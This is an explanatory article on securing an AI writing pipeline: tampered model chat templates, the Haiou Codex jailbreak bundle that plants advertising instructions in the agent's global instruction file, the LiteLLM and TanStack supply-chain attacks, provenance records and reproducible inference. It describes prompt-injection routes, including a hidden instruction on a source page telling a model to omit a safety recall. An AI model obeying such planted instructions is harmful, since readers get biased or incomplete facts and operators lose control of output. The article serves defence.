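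Fogel and colleagues consider this comparison impractical at scale, because many organisations change their templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules, and each change would raise an alarm. A publisher with two or three models can have someone read every difference, so the objection matters mainly for hubs with thousands of uploaders. The researchers suggest that hubs search for templates that test the user's text against a fixed phrase and then add a system instruction. An attacker can evade such a search by encoding the phrase or spreading the steps across the template. But Hugging Face had only 3,130 distinct GGUF templates in April 2026, so people could read the unusual ones.

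The publisher can also ignore the bundled template. In one demonstration, Fogel and colleagues used an ordinary llama.cpp setting to load their altered template from a separate file. An owner can use the same setting to load the developer's original.

If the owner rents a model through a company's interface, the company runs the chat template and the owner normally cannot inspect it. This arrangement removes the risk from unknown uploaders, but the owner depends on the company's security.

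An attacker can train a model to misbehave when a trigger appears, and reading the weights would not reveal this. The safest choice is a file from the developer's own account. If only someone else's compressed copy is available, the owner can repeat the compression from the original weights and compare the results. Comparing the compressed copy directly with the original weights does not work, because compression changes them.

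Once the owner has chosen a file, the pipeline should identify it by its digest instead of its name. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. A pipeline that requests the model again by name could then download a stranger's file. The digest has to cover the entire file, since a digest of the weights alone would still match after someone changed the template.

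### Prompt templates and shared instruction files

Other people's software may also be able to change the owner's prompt templates. A case from November 2026 involves a similar file. The security company Check Point examined Haiou, a free bundle that people install to get around the safety limits of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Haiou also edits Codex's global instruction file, which applies to all of the agent's work, so that Codex responds to a greeting such as "hi" or "are you there?" by advertising a website that sells access to AI models. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) named this kind of tampering.

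The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) reports that 403 people had bookmarked Haiou on GitHub and 77 had copied it by early November. Another free program, which gives Codex a graphical settings menu, also included the bundle, so some users may have installed it without looking for it.

The advertised service is not known to be malicious, and Check Point did not observe Haiou stealing data. But Drimel (2026) warns in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* that the same method could steer an agent's recommendations or bias its technical advice without the user noticing. In Check Point's tests, Anthropic's agent Claude Code recognised the injected instruction and refused to follow it. This is encouraging, but an advertisement in reply to a greeting is unusually easy to recognise.

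A change to an encyclopedia's prompt template could look much more ordinary. If the template tells the writer to mention safety recalls, deleting that instruction could affect every product article and leave no suspicious text to find. Adding "prefer the manufacturer's own test results" would look like editorial policy. An attacker could make either change with a stolen staff account or through a shared collection of prompts. If the staff maintain the pipeline with a coding agent, a bundle like Haiou could also lead the agent to edit the templates.

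The owner can keep these files under version control and require a second person to approve each change. Before each edition, the pipeline should compare the files' digests with those of the approved versions and stop if any differ. The check has to include the coding agents' global instruction files, which often sit outside the project's folder. Someone should also read the instructions before each edition, since they are only 400 words long.

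### How attackers reached LiteLLM

Software packages can do more damage than templates because they run code. A content pipeline could easily depend on LiteLLM, a model-calling library that attackers backdoored in March 2026. The attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner that many projects run automatically on their code. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces Trivy's compromise to an attacker who abused one of its automated jobs on GitHub.

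On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on the add-on that runs it on GitHub, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). A tag labels one state of the code, and anyone with the right access can move it to another. Projects that requested an old version by its tag could therefore receive the malicious code instead.

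LiteLLM's build service ran the security scanner Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three causes of the compromise: the build service did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, every step ran in the same environment, and that environment contained long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy needed only to read code, but the malicious version could also read the keys.

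The first poisoned version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second followed soon after. The attackers seem to have uploaded both directly, without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so reading that code would not have revealed the tampering.

In the first version, the malicious code ran when a program used one part of LiteLLM. In the second, it ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. The code collected passwords and keys, encrypted them and sent them to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a background program that could fetch more code from the attackers.

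Accounts differ on how long the poisoned versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The times in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) imply almost three hours. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure is probably the most reliable.

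Users downloaded the poisoned versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI used this to estimate how many installations simply took the newest version. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so

119,000 ÷ (1,700 × 152 minutes) ≈ 46 per cent

The share would be about a third using Snyk's higher figure of 3.4 million downloads a day. With either figure, many machines accepted new code that nobody had checked. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the program with its dependencies, was unaffected because it used fixed versions.

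### What the code could reach in a content pipeline

If the invented pipeline ran on one machine, the poisoned package could reach almost everything.

| Within reach | What an attacker could do | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's key | Run models at the owner's expense | Writing machine |
| Snapshots | Insert false claims after the download, and replace the digests to match | Reading machine, with read-only copies elsewhere |
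| Drafts | Change text before or after review | Writing machine |
| Website key | Replace any article after all the checks | Publishing machine |

The malicious code in LiteLLM was designed to steal keys, and none of these accounts mentions changes to anyone's text. But the malicious code could also fetch more code, so the attackers could have changed anything the infected program had permission to change.

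The owner can limit this by using three machines. The reading machine downloads pages and extracts their text. It needs internet access but not the website key. The writing machine runs the reader, writer and reviewer models on copies of the text. It can connect only to the model provider's address, or to no address if the models run locally. The publishing machine receives the approved articles, holds the website key and runs as few packages as possible.

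Only the writing machine would need LiteLLM. The poisoned version could have found the model provider's key there, but not the website key, and the network would have blocked the attackers' domain. If the publishing machine also kept a copy of each snapshot's digest, the poisoned code could not have changed a snapshot and then changed that copy to match.

A tampered package on the writing machine could still alter the drafts, since that machine has to handle them. The reviewer could run on a fourth machine with different software, so that one package could not both change a draft and approve it.

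Keys that expire quickly provide further protection, because a thief can use a permanent key long after stealing it, as PyPI warns. After the attack, LiteLLM began replacing its permanent publishing keys with short-lived ones. The encyclopedia publishes twice a year, so its website key could be valid for just one hour per edition.

Recovering from a poisoned package takes more than uninstalling it. Datadog advises replacing every key the package could have reached, rebuilding critical machines from clean copies and reviewing whatever those machines recently published. On a single-machine pipeline, the owner would have to review the entire current edition. With separate machines, the owner would still have to review the articles, but could keep the website key if the publishing machine never ran the package.

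### Fixing versions by digest

An owner can prevent unplanned updates with a lock file, which lists the exact version and digest of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. Some users received the poisoned version of LiteLLM only because another package required it.

Version numbers alone do not guarantee the same code, as the moved Trivy tags show. PyPI warns that a plain list of versions, which one of its standard commands produces, is not a lock file. Someone with a stolen account could also add a new file to an old release. PyPI now limits this risk by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, as Willison reported in September 2026.

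The timing of a lock file matters too. An owner who created one at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, using the newest version of every package, would have locked in the poisoned LiteLLM, and every later check would have confirmed that the machine had exactly that file.

### Waiting before updates

Many developers now wait before accepting a new release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that several package managers and GitHub's update service, Dependabot, added waiting periods in 2025 and 2026 to slow the spread of malicious releases. PyPI gives a three-day wait as its example.

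A waiting period blocks a poisoned release if somebody removes the release before the period ends. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM also published poisoned versions of Telnyx, a library for telephone services, on 27 March. Waiting periods would have had the following results for a machine that would otherwise have updated immediately:

| Waiting period | Poisoned LiteLLM (quarantined after 2 h 32 min) | Poisoned Telnyx (quarantined after 3 h 42 min) | Added delay for a security fix, if not exempt |
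|---|---|---|---|
| None | Installed | Installed | None |
| 3 hours | Blocked | Installed | 3 hours |
| 1 day | Blocked | Blocked | 1 day |
| 3 days | Blocked | Blocked | 3 days |
| 14 days | Blocked | Blocked | 14 days |

One day would have been enough in both cases. Longer periods protect against malicious code that takes longer to find. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) attributes the discovery of the malicious code in LiteLLM to a bug that made the code start endless copies of itself and crash the machines. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

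Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the problem first. If every user waited three days, no user's machine would crash on the first day and reveal the problem. Security researchers regularly scan PyPI packages, so discovery does not depend entirely on victims. A waiting period does not protect against a moved tag, because the version appears to be old, but checking the digest detects the change.

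Waiting delays security fixes, and attackers may already know about the flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, therefore exempt security updates from the waiting period by default. But Dependabot's security updates begin only after someone publishes an advisory about the flaw, according to *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), a study of Java packages. A fix released without an advisory would be delayed like any other update. The study also found that many projects adopt security releases very late even with Dependabot, so a three-day wait would often be a small part of the total delay.

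An attacker with a stolen publishing key could exploit an exemption by releasing a poisoned version just after a genuine advisory, when many users are skipping the wait. The owner should exempt only the version that the advisory names and read the changes before installing it.

Waiting before installing new releases helps most on machines that install software often. According to PyPI, the poisoned version of LiteLLM was available for 152 minutes. A machine that installed the newest version once a day, at a random time, had an 11 per cent chance of getting it (152 ÷ 1,440). With two installations a year, the chance was about 0.06 per cent. A build service that installed everything afresh each hour was certain to get it. The owner should therefore look first at the machines that update automatically, which may include the one that builds the website.

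An offline pipeline can wait a long time before installing new software because its reading and writing machines are idle for most of the six months between editions. The owner can choose package versions that are at least two weeks old, record their digests and check for new advisories on the day the run begins. The program that extracts text from PDFs opens strangers' files, so if it has a flaw, the owner can postpone the run until the fix is three days old. The web host should get security fixes as soon as someone has checked them, because attackers can reach it at any time.

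## Signed records of how an article was made

A signed provenance record shows which snapshots, templates and model produced a particular article. If a reader complains that the entry on water filters omits a safety recall, the owner can use the record to look up what went into that entry. A lock file shows only which software the owner meant to run, and a snapshot's digest shows only that a stored page has not changed. Many software publishers already attach a signed provenance record to each package.

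### From a digest to a checked statement

Once an article is finished, a program computes its digest and writes a short statement. The statement's subject is the article's name and digest, and the rest describes how the pipeline made the article. A signing program then signs the whole statement. Because the signature covers the digest, the recipient will notice if anyone attaches the statement to a different article.

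The recipient computes the article's digest and compares it with the one in the statement. Next, the recipient checks that the signature is valid and that the signer may vouch for this build system. SLSA requires recipients to accept only specific pairs of signer and build system, so they must reject a valid signature from an unknown signer. The recipient then decides whether the statement's contents are acceptable. For example, the prompt template's digest should match the version that the staff approved. In the invented pipeline, the publishing machine would make these checks before putting an article online.

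Software publishers usually combine three projects to produce signed records. in-toto defines the format of the statement, which can contain any kind of claim about any file. SLSA specifies what a statement about a build should contain and how far to trust it. Sigstore handles the signing. A program proves its identity to Sigstore with a short-lived token, receives a certificate for that identity, and signs the statement. A public log records each signature. The publisher therefore has no permanent signing key that could be stolen, and can search the log for signatures it didn't make.

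PyPI shows a real example of a signed record on its page for Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a small software library. The in-toto statement for each file of version 2.1.0 contains little more than the file's name and digest. Beside the statement, PyPI shows the exact state of the code the file was built from, the automated job that published it, and the number of the signature's entry in Sigstore's log.

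### SLSA's levels in plain words

Version 1.2 of SLSA grades how a producer builds files separately from how it looks after the source code. SLSA's *Build* and *Source* set out the requirements.

| Level | Requirement | What it would mean for the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the producer made the file | The owner can trace mistakes, but anyone can forge the record |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the record | Someone who alters an article after the run has no matching record |
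| Build 3 | The service also isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | A tampered package in one article's run cannot forge a record or affect another run |
| Source 1 | Version control | Every version of a prompt template has its own identifier |
| Source 2 | A permanent history, with a record of who changed what and when | The owner can find out who deleted the instruction to mention recalls |
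| Source 3 | Automatic enforcement of the owner's rules | Nobody can skip the required tests when changing a template |
| Source 4 | Approval of every change by two trusted people | One stolen staff account is not enough to change a template |

Controls on source code count only from the moment they take effect. If staff switch off two-person approval for an afternoon, they can't claim that the control was continuous and have to start again from a new version.

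SLSA uses "source" narrowly, for things that people wrote or reviewed directly, and does not trace their origins any further. The prompt templates and the pipeline's own code fit that definition, but the 120,000 web pages do not, because nobody on the staff wrote or read them. The pages resemble what SLSA calls dependencies, and a file's level does not depend on the level of its dependencies. The rule exists so that a project can improve its own security without waiting for all its suppliers. It also means that an article can reach Build Level 3 even if the process that made it used an anonymous forum thread.

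Many publishers now let coding agents edit their software. SLSA allows an owner to exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person approval if no one acting alone can influence its identity or code. A coding agent probably fails that condition, since a bundle such as Haiou can rewrite the agent's instructions and a planted document can mislead it. Staff should review the agent's changes as they would a stranger's.

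### A record for the water-filter article

SLSA's format was designed for software, but its definition of an artifact covers any fixed piece of data, including an article. A record for the two-stage pipeline could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | Place in SLSA's format |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Name and digest of the finished text | Subject |
| Process | Address of a document that explains how the pipeline writes an article | Build type |
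| Request | The title "Home water filters" and the edition number | External parameters |
| Snapshots | Address, digest and download time of all twelve pages | Resolved dependencies, with the time as an added note |
| Extracted text | Digest of the plain text from each page | Added note on each snapshot |
| Prompt templates | Digests of the readers' and the writer's instructions | Resolved dependencies |
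| Model | Name, version and digest of the whole file, including the chat template | Resolved dependencies, with the version as an added note |
| Software | Digests of the lock file and the pipeline's own code | Resolved dependencies |
| Settings | Digest of a file with the length limits, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's word choice varies | Resolved dependencies |
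| Build system | Address that identifies the writing machine and the people who run it | Builder |
| Run | Run number, start time and finish time | Metadata |
| Intermediate results | Digests of the readers' claim records and the first draft | By-products |
| Support for each sentence | The claim records and snapshots behind it | None, so the owner has to add a field |
| Review | Reviewer's name and version, digest of the text it read, and verdict | Separate attestation |

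SLSA already defines most of the fields. The owner has to add the details that matter for text but not for software, especially the link between each sentence and its evidence. SLSA permits extra fields, but recipients must ignore any they don't recognise. A program that didn't recognise a field for "the reviewer rejected this article" would therefore publish the article. The owner should record approvals instead, and set the publishing machine to block any article without one.

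The approval also has to include the digest of the text that the reviewer read. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) points out that a genuine approval can belong to an earlier version of a file. If the approval contained only the article's title, an attacker could change the draft after it was approved. Koch recommends repeating the check immediately before the approved action, in this case publication.

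The list of snapshots must be complete to be useful, but SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at Build Level 3. An offline pipeline can do better. If the program that starts each run gives the readers exactly twelve files and blocks their internet access, it can list every page they had. A complete list is much harder to produce if the writer can search the web while drafting.

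The model should not supply the list. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4o for the line numbers of the sentences behind its own answers and could not verify about half of them. A search program also did poorly. When it picked out the most relevant 10 per cent of a text, the model reproduced its original answer from that extract less than 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is now old, but an owner doesn't need a newer model for a list that an ordinary program can write. The two-stage design helps with single sentences, because the writer works from numbered claim records that a program has already matched to their pages.

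If the owner rents a model, the record cannot include a digest of the model file, only the name and version that the provider reports. *AEX* (2026) proposes that providers sign a statement linking each request to its output. The owner could then prove that the provider returned a given answer to a given prompt, but not which model file produced the answer or whether the provider had added a hidden prompt.

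The records take up little space. At an assumed 8 kilobytes each, 10,000 of them fill 80 megabytes. The owner also has to keep the 120,000 snapshots, because nobody can recover a page from its digest. At 200 kilobytes a page, they would need about 24 gigabytes. With both the records and the snapshots, the owner can also find the other articles that used a bad input.

### What a bill of materials adds

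A bill of materials lists the components of a product. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label believable. A software bill of materials helps owners find components with known flaws or unsuitable licences. For AI systems, the CycloneDX and SPDX formats can also list models, datasets, frameworks and configurations.

The encyclopedia would need one such list per edition, since all 10,000 articles use the same components. The list would mainly add information about how the developer made the model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (*Attesting LLM Pipelines*, 2026) suggest recording the training data, training code, software environment and main settings, and linking that record to the model file's digest. They also propose a separate set of claims about the release, including whether the file contains custom code, whether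 its format can run code on loading, what security scans found, and which permissions the model needs. The custom-code claim would be a natural place to mention a chat template.

In Tan and colleagues' design, a program reads these claims before a component enters the pipeline, then allows, quarantines or blocks the component. For example, an unknown uploader might supply an unsigned model file in a format that can run code. The program would quarantine the file and list what is missing, so that a person can ask for a safer format or better evidence. The proposal is sensible, but Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well it works.

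Much of the list will depend on unverified statements from the developer. One tool that Koch reviews, kBs-aibom, therefore marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. For a downloaded model, the training data will usually be "declared" at best. Koch also warns that listing a component does not authorise its use. Even a complete and accurate list could include the tampered model.

### Valid records on malicious packages

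On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of free tools for building web applications. They did this in six minutes, and all 84 versions had valid provenance records.

The attack began a day earlier, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). An attacker copied TanStack's code under another name and proposed a change from the copy. GitHub, which hosts the project, automatically ran a job on the proposed code. TanStack had given this job a trigger called pull_request_target, which gives a stranger's code the permissions of the real project. The attacker's code used those permissions to plant files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that several jobs share.

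TanStack's maintainers later merged unrelated changes, which started the real release job. The job loaded the poisoned cache and ran the planted code. That code searched the job's memory for the short-lived token that proved the job's identity, then used it to publish to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The attackers never stole a permanent npm key, and they used the token within minutes, so LiteLLM's move to short-lived keys after its own compromise would not have stopped them.

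The records correctly identified the repository, the branch and the release job, but that job had also run the attackers' code.

SANS Internet Storm Center described this as the first documented case of npm malware with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, but according to SLSA's own analysis, npm's built-in records reach only Level 2. That level requires a hosted service and a genuine signature but no isolation between runs. Level 3 forbids a run from planting files in a cache that another run uses, obtaining the platform's signing identity, or affecting the environment of a later run. All three happened here. SLSA concludes that a Level 3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache and therefore this route.

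No SLSA level covers the mistake that let the attackers in, because SLSA does not assess whether a project's automated jobs have safe triggers or more permissions than they need. The same trigger could let a stranger steal a publishing key directly, without touching a build. The levels also don't establish that the code in a build is the code its producer intended to run. Level 3 also depends on someone's honesty. For example, GitHub users can reach it by handing the build to a shared set of steps, but they must then trust whoever controls those steps.

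Requiring review of the source code would probably not have helped, since the planted files were in the cache and not in the code that the maintainers approved. A recipient who checked for the expected build system and release job would still have accepted the packages. But both release runs failed, because the malware broke one of TanStack's own tests. SLSA suggests an alert for any package that comes out of a failed run, and estimates that this could have shortened the exposure by hours. That estimate seems too high unless removing the packages took much longer than finding them, since outsiders noticed them within about 20 minutes. A user who waited a day before installing new versions would probably have avoided them. An independent rebuild from the same code would also have produced different files.

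The malware then spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers. TanStack has since removed the risky trigger, emptied its caches and pinned its automated steps to exact versions.

### What a record cannot prove about text

The same attack could work in parts of a content pipeline. Suppose the pipeline caches the plain text of each page, and a malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the extraction program. The attacker's code could then replace the cached text of a regulator's recall notice that a different article uses as a source. That article's record would list the right snapshot, but the model would have read the altered text. The owner can prevent this by giving each article its own cache. This adds no extra work in the invented pipeline, because no two articles share a page. The signing key belongs on the publishing machine, where a tampered package on the writing machine can't reach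 it.

Isolation protects much less against attacks through the source documents. TanStack ran a stranger's code with the project's own permissions, a mistake it could fix by removing one trigger. The encyclopedia gives strangers' text to its models in every run because that text is its source material.

Suppose the manufacturer's page contains the hidden instruction to leave out the recall, and a single-prompt version of the pipeline follows it. The record would list the page with its correct address and digest, along with the approved template and the right model and machine. Every digest would match and the signature would be valid, but the article would still lack the recall. A false claim about lead removal would pass in the same way.

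A program can record which words the model received, but no extra field can show which of them the model treated as instructions. Asking the model would add another claim that somebody has to check. Storing the readers' claim records helps more, because a person can then see that the newspaper's page yielded a record of the recall and that the writer left it out. The person has to compare the contents of the files to find this, and the signature shows only that they are the right files to compare.

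The snapshots have a similar limit. The digest proves that the pipeline used a certain file, but the owner's machine made that file. If the manufacturer denies publishing the false claim, the record cannot prove that it did. A copy of the page saved by a public web archive on the same day would be better evidence, as long as the site served the same page to the archive and the pipeline.

Even so, a sound record makes an investigation much shorter. If the water-filter article contains an error and its record passes every check, the owner can largely rule out later tampering, an unapproved template and a swapped model file. The remaining possible causes are the twelve pages, the approved components and an ordinary model error.

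*Beyond the Document* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a format that packages a report with its evidence, a list of digests, and separate signatures from the producer and the approver. Rhodes and Kang recomputed the digests in four such packages and found that they matched. They note that this does not confirm who approved the reports or whether the reports are accurate.

### The Machine Herald's checks

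The Machine Herald already applies many of these ideas to news. A contributor bot writes an article from at least two sources on an approved list of major news outlets, governments and academic institutions, then signs and submits it. A program checks the number of sources, their addresses, the signature and the digests. An AI system called the Chief Editor then reviews the article's quality and its use of sources. If the Chief Editor approves the article, the site publishes it with a provenance record and keeps an archived copy of each source.

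The site's description does not cover every detail, so the following results are inferences from how such checks work:

| Attack | Source rules | Signatures and digests | AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false page on a new domain | Catch it | Pass | Has nothing to review |
| A false press release that two approved outlets reprint | Pass | Pass | Might notice an implausible claim |
| A hidden instruction on an approved site | Pass | Pass | Might notice odd text, but is unlikely to notice an omission |
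| A tampered model or package on the bot's machine | Pass if the bot still cites approved pages | Pass, because the bot signs the altered article | Might notice, unless it uses the same component |
| A stolen bot key and two real but irrelevant sources | Pass | Pass | Catches it only by reading the sources |
| A change to the article between submission and review | Pass | Catch it | Not needed |
| Attacker code inside the publishing job | Already over | Pass if the code can reach the signing key | Already over |
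| A change on the web host after publication | Already over | Catch it only if someone compares the page with its record | Already over |

The source rules are the strongest protection against planted claims. They would have kept out the Reddit thread about Glorbo, the invented World of Warcraft feature. The requirement for two distinct sources is weaker than it looks, because news outlets often copy one another and the description includes no check for whether both sources got their information from the same place.

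The approved list would also deprive an encyclopedia of useful sources. Of the twelve pages on water filters, only the two newspaper stories and the public-health leaflet would clearly qualify. The article would lose the manufacturers' specifications, the product reviews and the owners' complaints. If both newspapers had used the same press release, only two independent sources would remain.

The signatures mainly protect an article after the bot has written it. The bot makes its own signature, so a valid one identifies the bot but does not show that its machine had not been compromised. For the writing stage, this seems closer to Build Level 1 than to Level 3. The description of the provenance record lists the digests of the article and the submission, the pipeline version and the signatures, but not the model, the prompt template or the settings. If the record lacks them, the site could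 not use it to find every article written by a tampered model.

The Machine Herald says no human can publish directly, but people still maintain the code, the approved list and presumably the editor's instructions. An attacker with a maintainer's account could therefore change the rules instead of an article. The site calls its records immutable because it stores them in Git, a version-control system, but an administrator can rewrite Git history unless the hosting service forbids it. This is why SLSA requires such a ban from Source Level 2 upwards.

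The Machine Herald's public *Provenance Records* list ten articles dated 4 and 5 April as "Verified". Readers could easily take this to mean that somebody confirmed the facts. "Signature and sources on file" would be more accurate.

### Content credentials for readers

Content credentials are meant for a wider public than in-toto statements, which few readers will inspect. A credential, also called a manifest, is a signed list of claims about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and was first used mainly for photographs and video. C2PA extended it to plain text in version 2.3.

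Encypher, which wrote the text part of the C2PA specification and sells related services, describes three methods in version 2.4 for attaching a credential to text. A web page can contain the credential in its code or link to it. A structured file, such as program code, can carry it in a comment. Plain text can carry it as invisible characters at the end, which are supposed to survive copying and pasting. C2PA's guidance also allows publishers to keep credentials in a separate store.

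The encyclopedia should link to an article's credential instead of embedding it in the text as invisible characters. Embedding relies on variation selectors, which normally adjust the look of the character before them. There are 256 of them, one for each possible byte value, so a 5,000-byte credential adds about 5,000 invisible characters to an article. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a discussion paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode standard, argues that using the selectors this way violates Unicode's rules. The embedded credential also looks just like an attack, so another pipeline that compares extracted text with an image of the page would flag the article, and a filter that removes invisible characters would delete the credential.

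Constable and Hadley suspect the European Union's AI Act helped prompt the scheme. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. It also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. A credential could help with the marking, but a plain notice on the page is easier for readers to understand.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove credentials, so readers can't infer anything about a text's origin from a missing credential. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that someone can also strip a credential and attach a new one with different claims. The new signature would be valid too, but it would come from another key. Golaszewski (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*,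 calls the standard promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

A reader who doubts the article's figure for lead removal would get more help from the evidence itself. In Rhodes and Kang's tests, an AI assistant with access to a report's packaged evidence fully answered 94 per cent of the questions answerable from the package. The same model fully answered 79 per cent when it used an ordinary search of the raw files. However, the researchers' company makes the format, and the overall advantage was only two or three percentage points on two of the four packages. An encyclopedia could more simply show the supporting quotation and the snapshot date beside each important claim.

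## Regenerating an article to check it

A signed record lists the snapshots, templates and model used to produce an article, but a compromised writing machine could supply a false list. Anyone who holds the same files can test the record by running the pipeline again and comparing the new text with the published article. Software developers have used this kind of check for more than a decade.

### Rebuilding programs from source code

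A build turns human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit copy of the program.

Suppose an intruder at a build service adds a back door to a program. The source code is clean and the signature is valid, so neither reveals the change. If three volunteers rebuild the program on their own machines, they will get identical files that differ from the published one.

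Mismatches usually have harmless causes, such as a build tool that writes the current time or a folder name into its output. Developers have spent years removing these from Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of packages. The Reproducible Builds project tests whether each package comes out the same when conditions change, and 96.9 per cent of packages in Debian's trixie release pass. Levsen's newer service rebuilds the files that Debian distributes. In May 2026 it reproduced 95.6 per cent of trixie's packages for standard PC processors, but only 82.7 per cent of the corresponding security updates. That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages would have to be reproducible to get into the next release.

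A matching rebuild shows that a program came from its source code. Levsen points out that if the source code is insecure, every program faithfully built from it is insecure too.

### Why one prompt gives many texts

To write a text, a language model computes a score for every token that could come next, then usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. If the owner sets the temperature to zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. In practice, rounding often makes the text differ.

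Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If two tokens have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

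*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the variation between runs to changes in batch size, the number of requests that the server handles together. With few requests, the graphics processor (GPU) may split one long sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end, while with many requests each core can do a whole sum by itself. The order of additions therefore depends on how busy the server is. The paper shows that a common explanation, that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row on a GPU.

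The lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the same mechanism could determine whether an article mentions a filter's weakness. When the lab switched to routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

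### The price of identical text

The fixed order made the model slower. On one GPU, a small Qwen model normally wrote 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. With the new routines it took 55 seconds, or 42 after the lab improved one of them. If the readers in the two-stage pipeline slowed by the same ratio as the improved version, they would need about 22 hours per edition instead of 13, and a complete second run would take another 22. A publisher with six months between editions would have time for both runs.

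Repeatability is harder for live services, where only some requests may need it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer. This forced the whole batch onto the slower routines and cut throughput by 56 per cent. An encyclopedia avoids this problem because all its requests need the same treatment. Newer methods also lose less speed. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines and controls the batch size, which raised throughput by 15 to 324 per cent compared with routines that give the same result at any batch size.

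A "deterministic" setting may not work for an owner's model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such settings in *Vosti*, using vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running open-weight models. They compared the models' raw scores under different batch sizes and other changes that a busy server makes. With a Llama model, three of four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. With a small Gemma model, the best configuration matched in 447 and the worst in 209. Many of these mismatches would not change a word of the text, but a few could. Their own program matched every time on all seven models they tried, and they proved that its design keeps the scores constant.

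An offline pipeline may not need special routines. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got identical results from unmodified software by keeping the same GPU type, software versions, model file, division of work between GPUs and batch size. Only the batch size normally changes during a run, and recording it takes one number per step. The encyclopedia's owner knows all 10,000 titles in advance, so they can fix the batches before starting. Cankaya found one exception, an older routine for some compressed models that adds partial sums in whatever order the cores finish.

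A checker can save time by regenerating only parts of a text. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, took 32 seconds to generate a 792-token answer and 2.6 seconds to regenerate its last 50 tokens. This requires identical hardware and software. If a text has k segments, an attacker has altered f of them, and each of q checkers picks r segments at random,

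chance of detection = 1 − [C(k − f, r) ÷ C(k, r)]^q

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r segments from k. A swapped model will probably change most segments, so one or two checks will usually be enough. If the attacker has altered one segment in twenty, three checkers who each test two segments have only a 27 per cent chance of finding it. The owner of the encyclopedia can afford to regenerate everything, and should.

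### When the provider owns the model

An owner who rents a model can't repeat the run in this way. The provider chooses the batch size, hardware and software, and may change any of them without telling customers. Once it replaces or withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can regenerate an old article to investigate a complaint, even if the owner recorded the model's name and version number. Keeping the prompts doesn't help, because a newer model would write a different article from them even without any tampering.

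The rest of the pipeline can still be checked. Ordinary programs extract the text, fill in the prompt template, match quotations to snapshots and lay out the page, and the owner can make all of these steps reproducible. If the pipeline stores every prompt and response, a second machine can rebuild each prompt from the snapshots and each page from the responses. A mismatch would reveal tampering before or after the model runs, but the owner still has to trust the provider for the model's own step.

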